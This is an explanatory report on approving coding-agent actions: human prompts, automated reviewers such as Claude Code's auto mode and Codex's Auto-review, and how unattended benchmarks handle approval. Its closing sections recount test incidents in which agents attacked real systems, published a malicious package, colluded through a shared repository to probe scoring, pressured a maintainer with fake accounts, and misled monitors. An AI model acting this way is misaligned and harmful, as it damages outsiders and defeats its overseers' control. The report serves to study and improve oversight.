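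Of the respondents, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This selectivity is sensible. Approval "without close review" in the survey by Wu and colleagues is therefore not always a mistake, since approving a familiar, low-risk command at a glance may be the right decision.

Self-reports probably make reviewers look better than they are. In the laboratory study *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers checked an agent's code, some of which contained defects that passed the visible tests. The programmers resolved only 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were reviewing code and had minutes for each task, so people who answer a permission prompt in seconds may be no better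 at judging their own performance.

### Letting users write the rules in advance

People who tire of permission prompts could instead make their decisions once, before the work starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August with 113 people from outside the software industry. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's goals and 7 were out of scope, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

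One group of participants approved every action individually. In another, an automated reviewer approved some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | Automated review first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
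| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Out-of-scope actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Out-of-scope actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time per person, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

*Source: Yan.*

The group that set its own rules blocked the fewest out-of-scope actions. After correction for multiple comparisons, its difference from individual approval remained statistically significant, but its difference from automated review did not. The main reason for the low blocking rate is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the prompt appeared. Of the 148 out-of-scope actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

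It is unclear why these participants approved so much. People who chose "never" saw no prompts in that category, so those who did see them may have been more permissive to begin with. This can't fully explain the approvals, because the group also blocked less overall. Participants' earlier preferences also predicted their later decisions poorly. In 56 cases, a participant saw a prompt for an action they had earlier said the agent should never take, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

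The automated group's 53.9% measures the participants' decisions, not the automated reviewer's. The reviewer sent all seven out-of-scope actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. Participants in this group saw 10 prompts instead of 18 but did no better than those who saw all 18. A session this short probably causes little fatigue, but the result suggests that cutting the number of prompts isn't enough by itself.

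The experiment used everyday tasks, and a developer might write stricter rules for a code repository. The results are still a reason to prefer "never" over "ask" for actions that should never happen. Every private-data action in the simulation was out of scope, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without blocking anything in scope, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

### Asking for decisions people can make

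People seem to engage most with plans, which describe the work in ordinary language before the agent starts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes systems that replace step-by-step prompts with one decision about a plan. The coding agent Devin adds a second checkpoint for the finished code. However, an agent can depart from an approved plan, as the one at PocketOS might have done when it improvised the deletion, so plan approval needs to be combined with a sandbox or deny rules that hold during the run.

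Individual prompts are best kept for actions that are hard to undo or that reach outside the project. Practitioners say they already check deletions and unexpected requests more carefully, and a sandbox with narrow allow rules can cover routine edits and test runs. But even early in a session, Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands, so rare prompts also have to make the danger clear. A deletion prompt could name the production database instead of showing its identifier, quote the user's original instruction, and state whether a backup exists. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action can be rolled back and adding stronger warnings when it can't.

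No one knows how many prompts a person can review well. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists a maximum load for each reviewer as one control, with agents slowed or paused when requests exceed it. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) modeled reviewer fatigue with a simulated curve and noted that a measured curve for agent actions was still missing. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is some evidence, but two data points are too few to set a limit.

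Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review Claude's high-stakes changes to production systems. In March, it said that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Both positions depend on a reviewer much better than the average tester in Anthropic's study, so a company relying on such reviewers should check that it has them.

The company can estimate how often reviewers catch dangerous requests by planting harmless copies of such requests among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers refuse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also includes this control. A precise estimate requires a fair number of planted requests. If reviewers refuse 7 out of 50, the estimated catch rate is 14%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 7% and 26%. The company should also count refusals of ordinary requests, since a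 reviewer can pass the test by blocking everything.

Planted requests may also make people more alert, which would inflate the estimate, though the effect may be brief. In the code-review experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

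## How well automated reviewers replace people

An automated reviewer answers in seconds and isn't affected by boredom. In Anthropic's tester study, auto mode blocked 89% of the clearly dangerous commands, while people blocked 13.6%, but this is one of the more favorable results. Auto mode let through about 6% of dangerous or unauthorized actions in one 2026 test and 81% in another. Much of the difference comes from what each test counted as a bad action and how much information the reviewer had about it.

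### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode takes each action through a fixed order and stops at the first step that settles it. In outline, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gave this order in November 2026:

1. The harness checks the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an allow rule normally lets it run, and an ask rule brings up a prompt.
2. If no rule matches, the agent may read files and edit those inside the project folder without review, apart from some protected paths.
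3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, a second model that is Claude Sonnet 5 by default.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and can look for another way.

In the failing-test example, the edit to the source file runs at step 2. Anthropic lets edits inside the project through because the user can inspect them later with version control. Each `npm test` goes to the classifier unless the user has an allow rule for that command. A rule that allows every Python script would have no effect, because Claude Code suspends such broad rules in auto mode. If it kept them, the classifier would never see the commands that can do the most damage.

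The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it is told to err on the side of blocking and answers only yes or no. Most actions pass this stage and run at once. If an action is flagged, the classifier gets the same input again and reasons about it before deciding. The second stage can therefore approve a harmless action that the first stage flagged, but it can't block a dangerous one that the first stage let through.

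The classifier reads the user's messages, Claude's tool calls (except simple lookups) and the project's `CLAUDE.md` file of standing instructions. It doesn't read Claude's prose, so Claude can't get an action approved by writing, for instance, that the user had implicitly agreed. It also doesn't read tool results, because a file or web page may contain planted instructions. A separate probe scans those results before Claude reads them.

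The classifier receives only the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, so if the user writes "cancel my job" and Claude proposes to cancel job `abc123`, it can't tell whether Claude looked up the ID or guessed it. When Anthropic added Claude's prose and the tool results, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. It missed the fewest when given only tool calls, but then it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

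Anthropic has since given the classifier a few facts that the harness collects itself. For example, before a command that would discard any uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` and shows the classifier whether there is any.

The classifier is meant to read permission narrowly. For example, "you can force-push" doesn't authorize a force push, which overwrites a branch's history, unless the user also names the branch. An instruction such as "don't push" blocks pushes until the user lifts it. However, the classifier finds that instruction by rereading the conversation, so the block can be lost when the harness shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

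### How Codex's Auto-review decides

OpenAI's Auto-review sends requests to cross the sandbox boundary, such as to download a package, to a separate Codex agent instead of the user. If that agent approves, the action runs. If not, the harness sends the main agent the reason and an instruction to find a materially safer path or ask the user. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may refuse again.

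| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reads, edits inside the project, most actions covered by narrow allow rules | Whatever the sandbox and standing rules already permit |
| Reviewer sees | User messages, most tool calls, `CLAUDE.md`, a few facts from the harness | User messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results |
| Reviewer doesn't see | Claude's prose, tool results | The agent's hidden reasoning |
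| After repeated blocks | Manual prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The turn stops after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

*Source: Anthropic; OpenAI.*

Auto-review can see tool results, so it could check who owns job `abc123`, and it can run read-only commands to find out more. But text planted in a file can also reach it. OpenAI doesn't say why it withholds the hidden reasoning, though Anthropic's concern about persuasion would apply there too.

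The last row of the table matters for benchmarks because a scripted run has nobody to prompt. In March, Anthropic said that such runs ended when auto mode reached its limit. According to its November documentation, Claude keeps working without running the blocked action. The same series of blocks could therefore end a task in one version of Claude Code and delay it in another.

In a snapshot of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 needed approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, which is 240 times as often.

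These numbers show how rarely Auto-review blocks an action, but not how often its decisions are correct, because the 7 denied actions might have been harmless and some of the 713 approved ones might have been harmful. To estimate the share of dangerous actions it catches, OpenAI tested it on synthetic cases in which an agent transferred data, weakened security or did something irreversible without the user intending it. Auto-review denied 90.3% of them. At that rate, if 5 of every 720 requests were dangerous, it would approve about one dangerous request in every 1,440 requests.

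The catch rate doesn't cover the 9,280 actions that stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the reviewer. An agent that deletes the wrong source folder inside its workspace doesn't cross the sandbox boundary, so only the sandbox and version control limit the damage. OpenAI also reports that its own testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and it doesn't present Auto-review as a security guarantee.

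### Auto mode's error rates

In March, Anthropic published results for each stage of the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time. "Overeager" actions are those in which Claude tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized.

| | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls by employees) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
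| Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

*Source: Anthropic.*

The second stage cuts false blocks from about 1 in 12 harmless actions to 1 in 250, but it more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. Most users would probably accept that trade, since they would soon switch to bypass mode if the reviewer blocked 1 in 12 harmless actions.

The 17% is about 9 of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore omits overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

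In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no change that was worth its side effects.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested the classifier in a two-week pilot by inserting synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of successful attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo retested it on both the shared attacks and attacks Anthropic had never seen, and the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

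The unseen attacks are the better evidence, because Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to them. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Neither company's account gives the change in false blocks, so part of the improvement may simply come from blocking more actions overall. The attacks were also more malicious than Claude's ordinary mistakes, so the 7% figure doesn't estimate the miss rate in everyday use.

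Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises the question of when a reviewer should step in, which a single miss rate doesn't measure. The reviewer can block a risky change as soon as the agent writes it, which may be long before it could cause harm, or wait until the agent runs or publishes it, which leaves fewer chances to act.

OpenAI's miss rate on overeager cases was 9.7% and Anthropic's was 17%, but these figures don't show which product is better. OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones, and no outside group had set or checked the difficulty of either set.

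### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for differences in actual use. From May to June 2026, when auto mode was still optional, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to data use. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

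Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode included an unrequested harmful action of severity 7 or above. Manual mode had the higher share at every severity level Anthropic tested.

However, users probably chose a mode based on the stakes. Anyone who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes personally put their riskiest work in the manual group, which could create a gap even if the two kinds of approver were equally good. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if the most careful users stayed with manual approval.

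The percentages also cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse. Auto mode would be worse whenever the systems flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, but auto mode lets Claude work for longer without a pause, so its sessions may well contain more to flag.

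Using a model as the grader is a smaller problem. If the grader wrongly marked harmless sessions as harmful equally often in both groups, it would raise both percentages without creating a gap. It could distort the comparison if it treated the two modes differently. For example, a grader that counted a click on "approve" as an explicit request would understate the harm in manual sessions. Anthropic reports no check of the grades against human judgment.

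The change of default in August allows a fairer comparison, because it moved many users who had never set a mode to auto mode on a date they didn't choose. Anthropic could compare all of these users' sessions, flagged or not, in the weeks before and after the change. Until someone does that, the session data are weak evidence that auto mode prevents a lot of harm. The tester study is stronger on this point because both approvers judged the same commands.

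### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Auto mode did far worse in its first independent evaluation. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 maintenance requests that stated a clear goal but left the exact target, the extent of the effects or the level of risk unclear. They checked each of the 253 resulting changes against an answer key. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the authorized scope (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

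Part of the shortfall comes from auto mode's design, because 36.8% of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier also missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work.

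The earlier cleanup example shows how much the workload matters. For 1,000 commands, one of them dangerous, the expected loss without any approver was 480 minutes. With the error rates from Anthropic's data, auto mode would cut that to about 82 minutes and wrongly block 4 commands. With the stress-test rates for reviewed actions, the loss would be about 337 minutes, with about 319 false blocks. If each false block took more than about 27 seconds of the user's time, that reviewer would be worse than none. Often a false block delays only the agent, as Claude tries another route, but 319 of them would bring back the manual prompts.

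In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (November 2026) ran the same 128 requests through Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. The Codex and Qwen Code reviewers blocked authorized actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones, although the differences could be due to chance.

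In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include that limit. When the agent proposed deleting someone else's files, the reviewer approved. In the study, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that, like this one, appeared in neither the request nor any tool result. A careful person given the same information might have approved many of those actions too.

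Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With stated limits | Authorized actions blocked: original request | With stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
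| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

*Source: Yang and colleagues. The first column differs from the original runs because the reviewers judged the actions afresh, and the Codex range covers two runs.*

Both kinds of error fell, whereas a stricter reviewer would have blocked more acceptable actions as well as more unacceptable ones. The agents also improved when they repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

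Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not make up for the lack of this information. With a larger OpenAI model, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the model refused to answer at the second stage and the harness treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code's false blocks on a separate set of 224 authorized actions also rose, from 23 to 134.

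Tool results helped reviewers only when the limits were explicit. Yang and colleagues tested nine models with a common review procedure on cancellations of jobs by number. With stated limits but no tool results, the models missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations; with both, they missed 4%. A reviewer needs to know both that a job belongs to a colleague and that colleagues' jobs are off limits. Anthropic's decision to hide tool results therefore makes such misses more likely.

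Automated reviewers sometimes approved out-of-scope actions even when they had complete information. Codex's reviewer rates both how well the request authorizes an action and how risky the action is. In one run with stated limits, it approved 16 of 30 out-of-scope actions that it had rated as poorly authorized and medium risk. In nearly all of those 16, its explanation mentioned that the action was small, contained or reversible. Approving such actions may be sensible for a user who wants few interruptions, but it didn't follow the limits set in the request.

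Yang and colleagues took the sentences stating the limits from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. Users would have to think of them on their own, and Yan's experiment with user-written rules suggests that many wouldn't. Limits that stay the same across tasks, such as "only touch resources I own", would offer a more realistic gain because a team can write them once in a standing instruction file.

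### Commands that hide their effects

A reviewer can know what the user allows and still not know what a command will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. The project's Makefile determines what `make clean` deletes. In one project it removes only the `build` folder, and in another the source code and the repository's history. The request and the command are identical, so a reviewer that reads only those must give the same answer in both cases.

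Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs the command before deciding:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container the agent is working in, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there, records what the command does and holds back the output.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and reads of protected files such as credentials.
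4. A model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent gets the output. If it blocks, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

They tested Caper on SABER, a benchmark of 716 tasks in small software projects (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Some projects contain planted instructions. Others offer the agent a risky shortcut, or include a warning showing that the user's reasonable-sounding request is unsafe. SABER scores a run by the commands the agent executed and the state of the project afterwards, so an agent gets no credit for just sounding careful.

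Wu and colleagues used the 682 tasks that need only shell commands. They also built a second benchmark with 102 dangerous tasks, in which a project's own tool does what the user asked but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request, command and files, except that the tool is harmless. The twins make it possible to detect a reviewer that scores perfectly on the dangerous tasks only because it blocks everything.

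| | SABER: harmful outcomes | SABER: completed safely | Harmful command blocked | Safe twin blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | – | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 62.7% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 84.3% | 1.0% |

*Source: Wu and colleagues.*

Auto mode had the lowest harm rate on SABER of the six existing systems compared, at 14.8%; the highest was 21.2%. But its rates were identical on dangerous tasks and their safe twins, which shows that it couldn't distinguish between them. When Wu and colleagues removed the report of a command's observed effects from Caper's own reviewer, it treated almost everything unfamiliar as suspect and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Asking a model to predict the effects reduced harm about as much as observing them did, but 61.8% of the safe twins were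 still blocked, so observation mattered most for clearing harmless commands.

Wu and colleagues tested auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so the auto mode row doesn't describe the product as Anthropic ships it. Caper's reviewer used the same two models, which makes the comparison between methods fair, and the result inside Claude Code is the closest match. They also corrected false alarms in SABER's scoring. Under the original scoring, the rates are 9.0% for Caper and 16.0% for auto mode, which doesn't change the conclusion.

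Running commands before review adds fairly little delay. The snapshot and tracing add about half a second to an approved command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one, on top of the roughly three seconds the reviewing model takes.

Caper can undo only what happens inside its container. For the PocketOS deletion, its report would have shown an attempt to contact Railway, but not that the volume held the production database, because the request would never have left the container. Letting the request through to see its effect would have deleted the database. Wu and colleagues also note that a tool can behave differently the next time it runs, and they didn't test attackers who adapt to the system. For actions on remote systems, a reviewer still needs the provider to offer a preview or a delayed deletion like the one Railway introduced.

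## Running a benchmark with nobody to approve actions

When a benchmark runs with no approver, the harness may still prompt for permission and the model may still output a question, so the benchmark's developers must decide in advance how their code will respond. They also need other ways to prevent harm that an approver might have stopped. In 2026, three organizations discovered that agents under test had acted against real companies or people.

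### Why benchmarks leave people out

The most obvious obstacle is the number of runs. For *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues ran four coding agents about 7,500 times in total. Suppose each run had 50 tool calls and the harness asked for permission before 15.8% of them, as Kiro's does. At 15 seconds per prompt, one person would need about 250 hours to answer them all, and would have to start again for the next model. Prompts would also arrive at night, and a run that waits until morning may hit its time limit.

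People don't approve actions consistently either. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. If one person approved actions all day, the models tested in the afternoon would probably get less scrutiny than those tested in the morning.

A reviewer's skill can also affect the score. If the agent asks to delete a branch and the reviewer replies "no, the other one", the reviewer has done part of the task. The score might interest a company that plans to give the same agent similar reviewers, but it doesn't measure what the model can do alone.

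### Six ways to respond

Qu and colleagues use a cleanup request that shows how much the response matters. The folder contains two project files, two pieces of trash and `.env.old`, which holds the only copy of some production credentials. A cautious agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. Suppose it asks, "Should I delete `.env.old` too?" A benchmark could handle this in any of six ways:

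| Choice | What the agent sees | What the log can show | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass mode | Results of its actions, but usually no answer | Actions, with no approval decisions | It deletes the credentials, or stops with the task unfinished |
| Fixed reply | The same sentence after every question | Each question and the reply | It takes "yes" as consent, or keeps asking |
| Instruction never to ask | An extra line in the task | Few or no questions | It guesses, and the guess looks like a decision |
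| End the run | Nothing further | The question, as the last entry | Its caution looks like inability |
| Scripted rule | Approval or denial by type of action | Each decision and the rule behind it | A rule blocks a step the task needs |
| Automated reviewer | Approval, or denial with a reason | Each decision and the reviewer's version | The reviewer blocks good actions or misses bad ones |

Bypass mode handles permission prompts but doesn't answer the agent's questions. If the agent writes a question as ordinary text and ends its turn, the harness may treat the task as finished. In the cleanup task, the trash would be gone and the credentials intact, so the agent could pass. In a bug-fixing task, an agent that asked before editing anything would fail every test that depends on the fix. A developer can tell these runs from ordinary failures only if the log includes the agent's last message.

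Bypass mode can also vary between accounts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code still doesn't automatically approve connector tools that an organization has set to "ask", or file reads outside the working folders if a setting blocks them. Scripted runs deny any call that would still prompt for approval, so two laboratories could run the same script and get different denials.

The wording of a fixed reply matters. Answering "yes" gives the agent permission to delete the credentials, although few real users would allow that. If the benchmark then counts the deletion as an out-of-scope action, it penalizes the agent for following its user's answer. "Continue" is ambiguous. A better reply would be "Nobody is available to answer. Stay within the original request." This grants no new permission, but like the other replies, it can't supply a missing fact. The harness also needs to limit the number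 of replies, because an agent that keeps asking the same question could use up its budget.

Telling an agent never to ask questions affects it from its first step, before it has found anything to ask about. Copilot's `--no-ask-user` option has a similar purpose. An agent told not to ask leaves little sign of doubt in its log, so a lucky guess looks the same as a well-founded decision. Developers can find out some of what the agent was unsure about by telling it to leave uncertain items alone and list them in its final message.

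Ending the run when the agent asks a question keeps it on record and prevents any later damage, but someone still has to decide how to score the run. Asking rates varied widely in UnderspecBench, so if a benchmark failed every run that ended this way, some agents would lose almost no runs and others nearly half.

A scripted rule gives the same answer every time. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode, for example, allows only file reads inside the working folders and tools approved in advance, although an extension the user has installed can still approve some other calls. A rule against all deletions would make the cleanup task impossible. A rule that allowed deleting only the two trash files would reveal most of the answer.

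An automated reviewer doesn't need a separate rule for each task, but it depends on context that a benchmark may not provide. The task description is often the only user message, so the reviewer has nothing else to treat as authorization. By default, Anthropic's auto mode trusts only the code repository the agent is working in. If a task takes place on a fictional company's network, the reviewer may treat that company's servers as external unless the developers describe them in the reviewer's settings.

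Repeated blocks can also end a run early. When no user was present, the March version of auto mode ended the run after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. At the 0.4% false-block rate from Anthropic's own traffic, harmless actions would almost never have triggered either limit. At the 31.9% rate that Ji, Li and colleagues found for ambiguous maintenance requests, three false blocks in a row would have come after about 44 reviewed actions on average, assuming independent blocks. Newer versions no longer end the run, so the log should record the version of Claude Code as well as the reviewer's model.

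### What named harnesses do

Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and the open-source agent OpenHands with their permission checks disabled. Even so, OpenHands took far fewer out-of-scope actions than the other three. The researchers describe OpenHands as an "ask-to-continue" framework and the others as permissive.

The researchers also had to record actions in two ways. One program logged shell commands, but the agents' built-in tools for reading, editing and searching files don't go through the shell, so a second program read each product's own event stream. They also compared the files before and after each run. If they had logged only shell commands, they would have had no record of an agent overwriting `.env.old` with its editing tool.

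OpenHands also has evaluation code for SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports on GitHub. That code has sent a fixed "continue" message when the agent stops to ask something. Anyone comparing OpenHands scores should check whether the versions that produced them still sent this message, and how it was worded. Anyone reading the code of SWE-agent, another harness for the same benchmark, should check what happens when the model asks a question instead of issuing a command.

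For commercial agents, the approval setting may be in a separate piece of code. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, can run these agents through adapters in a framework called Harbor. The adapter starts the agent, and its launch options determine whether the agent runs in bypass mode or under another rule. Inspect, a framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lets evaluators set approval policies. If a report names only the framework, readers can't tell who or what approved the actions.

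### Tests that reached real systems

The three sets of incidents in 2026 all came from cybersecurity tests. In a typical test, an agent has to break into a simulated target and retrieve hidden data. The evaluators had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure what the models could do.

In September, Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents involving seven runs and four Claude models. The prompts said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that ran the evaluation.

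In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records while attacking a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's. An internal research model broke into other parties' accounts but stopped once it identified them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

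The test environments were wrongly assumed to be offline. Telling Claude that they were offline probably made matters worse, because it gave the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that explanation. By September, it had concluded that the models had also disregarded considerable evidence that the systems were real. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger evidence, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

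OpenAI's incident was much larger. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July on ExploitGym, a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they installed software through a shared package repository. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through it, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were trying to find out how the benchmark was scored.

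Earlier incidents had been warnings. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the same repository, and on July 4 their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked on the vulnerability and switched to a fresh copy of the repository. It approved a restart on July 7, but by the next day agents were exchanging messages again because they still shared a service that wasn't designed to keep its users apart.

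The benchmark also contributed. METR cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and many had enough budget to keep looking for days.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI deliberately gave the model internet access so that agents could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI found no resulting harm.

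According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time of the incident and no longer is. AISI had accepted the risk of that access with earlier models, and says it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. It had also assumed that a model with alignment training would leave outsiders alone without being told to. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but agents also went beyond the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

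Ordinary coding benchmarks are less dangerous because the agent has no instructions to attack anything. Anthropic considers the behavior seen in its own incidents unlikely in normal use. But a bug-fixing benchmark can also have an untested network, a shared package server or tasks with no solution.

### Whether an approver would have helped

None of these reports tested what would have happened with a person approving each action. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic, which checked its automated defenses against the three incidents it had studied in depth. The auto mode classifier would have blocked two of them, and the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. These checks can't show what the models would have tried after being blocked. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, which leaves plenty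 of time to look for another route.

A human approver might have shared the evaluators' mistaken belief that the test was offline, and approved an upload to PyPI as a harmless step in a simulation. Refusing anything that looked like an attack would not have helped either, because the task was to attack the target. The approver would have needed to know which systems were part of the exercise, and none of Anthropic's four prompts included that information.

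The model's reasoning could also have misled a reviewer. When Anthropic tested newer monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, it found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. This supports the decision to hide Claude's prose from auto mode's reviewer.

Human review did help in AISI's case, where the open-source project's maintainer refused the malicious code despite pressure from the fake accounts. But the maintainer was reviewing a contribution to their own project, which is very different from answering one of many permission prompts in a test. AISI says that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on human vigilance.

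Asking the agent itself whether an action is acceptable looks like a poor substitute for human approval. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the AISI test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

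The agents in OpenAI's test rarely considered alerting a person. METR searched all its transcripts and found three to six cases in which an agent considered it, and none in which an agent did it. One agent's reasoning included the words "We can notify? No user." Some agents consulted each other instead. One asked the others for consent before emailing a real researcher, and dropped the plan when another objected. A different agent announced a higher-stakes plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived.

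### Containing an unattended run

AISI (2026) wrote in October that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. For a coding benchmark, the most important measure is to close the network and test that it is closed. A statement in the prompt that there is no internet access is not evidence of this. Before each run, a script inside the agent's environment should try to reach several outside addresses, and the harness should cancel the run if any attempt succeeds. During long runs, the script should repeat the test at intervals.

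A closed network also stops the agent from downloading software packages. Developers can put the packages in each environment beforehand, which avoids a shared server like OpenAI's. If a test needs outside access, they can allow only the addresses it uses. AISI is building such controls into its cyber tests and now requires a reason for granting internet access.

The environment should contain no real credentials. Fake services can accept fake tokens, and the key the harness uses to call the model can stay outside the agent's reach. This also limits what the agent can spend. During its incident, Mythos 5 tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. An open network is still unsafe after local credentials are removed. The agents in OpenAI's test found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet.

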